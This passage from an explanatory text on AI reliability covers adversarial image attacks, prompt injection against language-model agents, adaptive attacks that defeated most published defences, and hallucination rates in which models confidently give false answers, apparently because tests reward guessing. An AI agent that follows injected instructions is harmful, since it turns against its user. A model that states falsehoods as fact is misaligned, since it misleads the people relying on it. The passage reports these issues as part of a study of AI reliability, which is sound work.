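Deliberate attacks have proved much harder to stop. The best-tested defence for images is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used it to train what was then the most robust network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. It classified 74 percent of attacked images correctly, while the best networks get almost all unaltered ones right. They predicted from the trend in their results that more scale would slowly raise robustness to a ceiling of about 90 percent. They estimated that people would also level off near 90 percent, because some attacks change the pictures so much that the original label no longer fits.

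The most serious text-based attack on language model agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to get the agent to follow them instead of its user's. In 2024 Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found that larger language models were not consistently harder to attack unless developers also trained them against attacks. In January 2025 a team at OpenAI found that many attacks succeeded less often when a model used more computation before answering, though some still worked. Scale alone did not solve the problem, but further training and computation reduced it without the explicit rules about objects that Kansky's team had favoured.

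According to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), Google says the success rate of indirect prompt injection against its Gemini 4 Carbon model has fallen to zero. But results on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of how a model will fare against an attacker who studies the defence first. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

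### Confident wrong answers

Language models also make a mistake that nobody has to provoke, which is to state something false when they don't know the answer. Researchers call this hallucination. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models get no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. In the paper that introduced the test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, defined the hallucination rate as

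hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Here i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct answers and a the number of questions the model declined to answer. The rate excludes correct answers, so it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get fully right, not among all its answers.

For example, GPT-5 got 39 percent of all questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it gave wrong answers to 0.81 × 61, or about 49 percent, of the questions. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 percent right, but its hallucination rate was 26 percent, so it gave wrong answers to about 22 percent, fewer than half as many as GPT-5. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

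The next table gives the firm's figures from autumn 2026. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum.

| Model | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
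| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

General ability does not explain these differences. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test in November, yet it guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Carbon, which led the test in October, guessed on only 11 percent of such questions, so a model can have broad knowledge and still rarely guess when it lacks the answer.

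The rate can also change quickly. It fell by 41 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Earlier, it fell by 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Such large changes between successive models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model and is not a fixed property of neural networks.

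Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models guess rather than decline to answer because most tests reward guessing. If only right answers earn a point and nothing is deducted for wrong ones, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average, while declining gains nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above half. Artificial Analysis now bases 5 percent of its overall ranking on low hallucination rates, so developers have some reason to train models to decline.

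The questions were chosen to be hard for models without search, so these rates overstate how often people get false answers in everyday use. But they show that many leading models are poor at recognising the limits of their knowledge.

### Do people do any better?

People and animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe students who pass exams by memorising the chapter, and rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Online workers scored only 76 percent on HANS, though language experts scored 97. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that images altered to fool networks could also mislead people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second.

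On HANS, however, the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no (75 and 77 percent), while the networks were nearly perfect on one and nearly always wrong on the other. People's mistakes are also more independent. If three people each err independently on 10 percent of cases, a majority of them will be wrong on only 2.8 percent. A majority vote doesn't help with three copies of a network that have the same blind spot, because they will be wrong on the same cases.

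A system can be useful without being perfectly reliable, but how reliable it needs to be depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes three hours, the system has to be right about 95 percent of the time to be worth using. It can be right much less often if someone can easily check its answers. Lean could reject any faulty step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude's mistakes wasted only time and computing power.

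That reply is weakest for deliberate attacks, because an attacker doesn't send typical inputs. If an attack works once in 1,000 independent attempts, someone who can try 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A model reliable enough to summarise a company's reports may therefore not be safe to manage an inbox that strangers can write to. Companies can limit the damage by requiring a person's approval before an agent sends money or private files, but this removes some of the benefit of using one.
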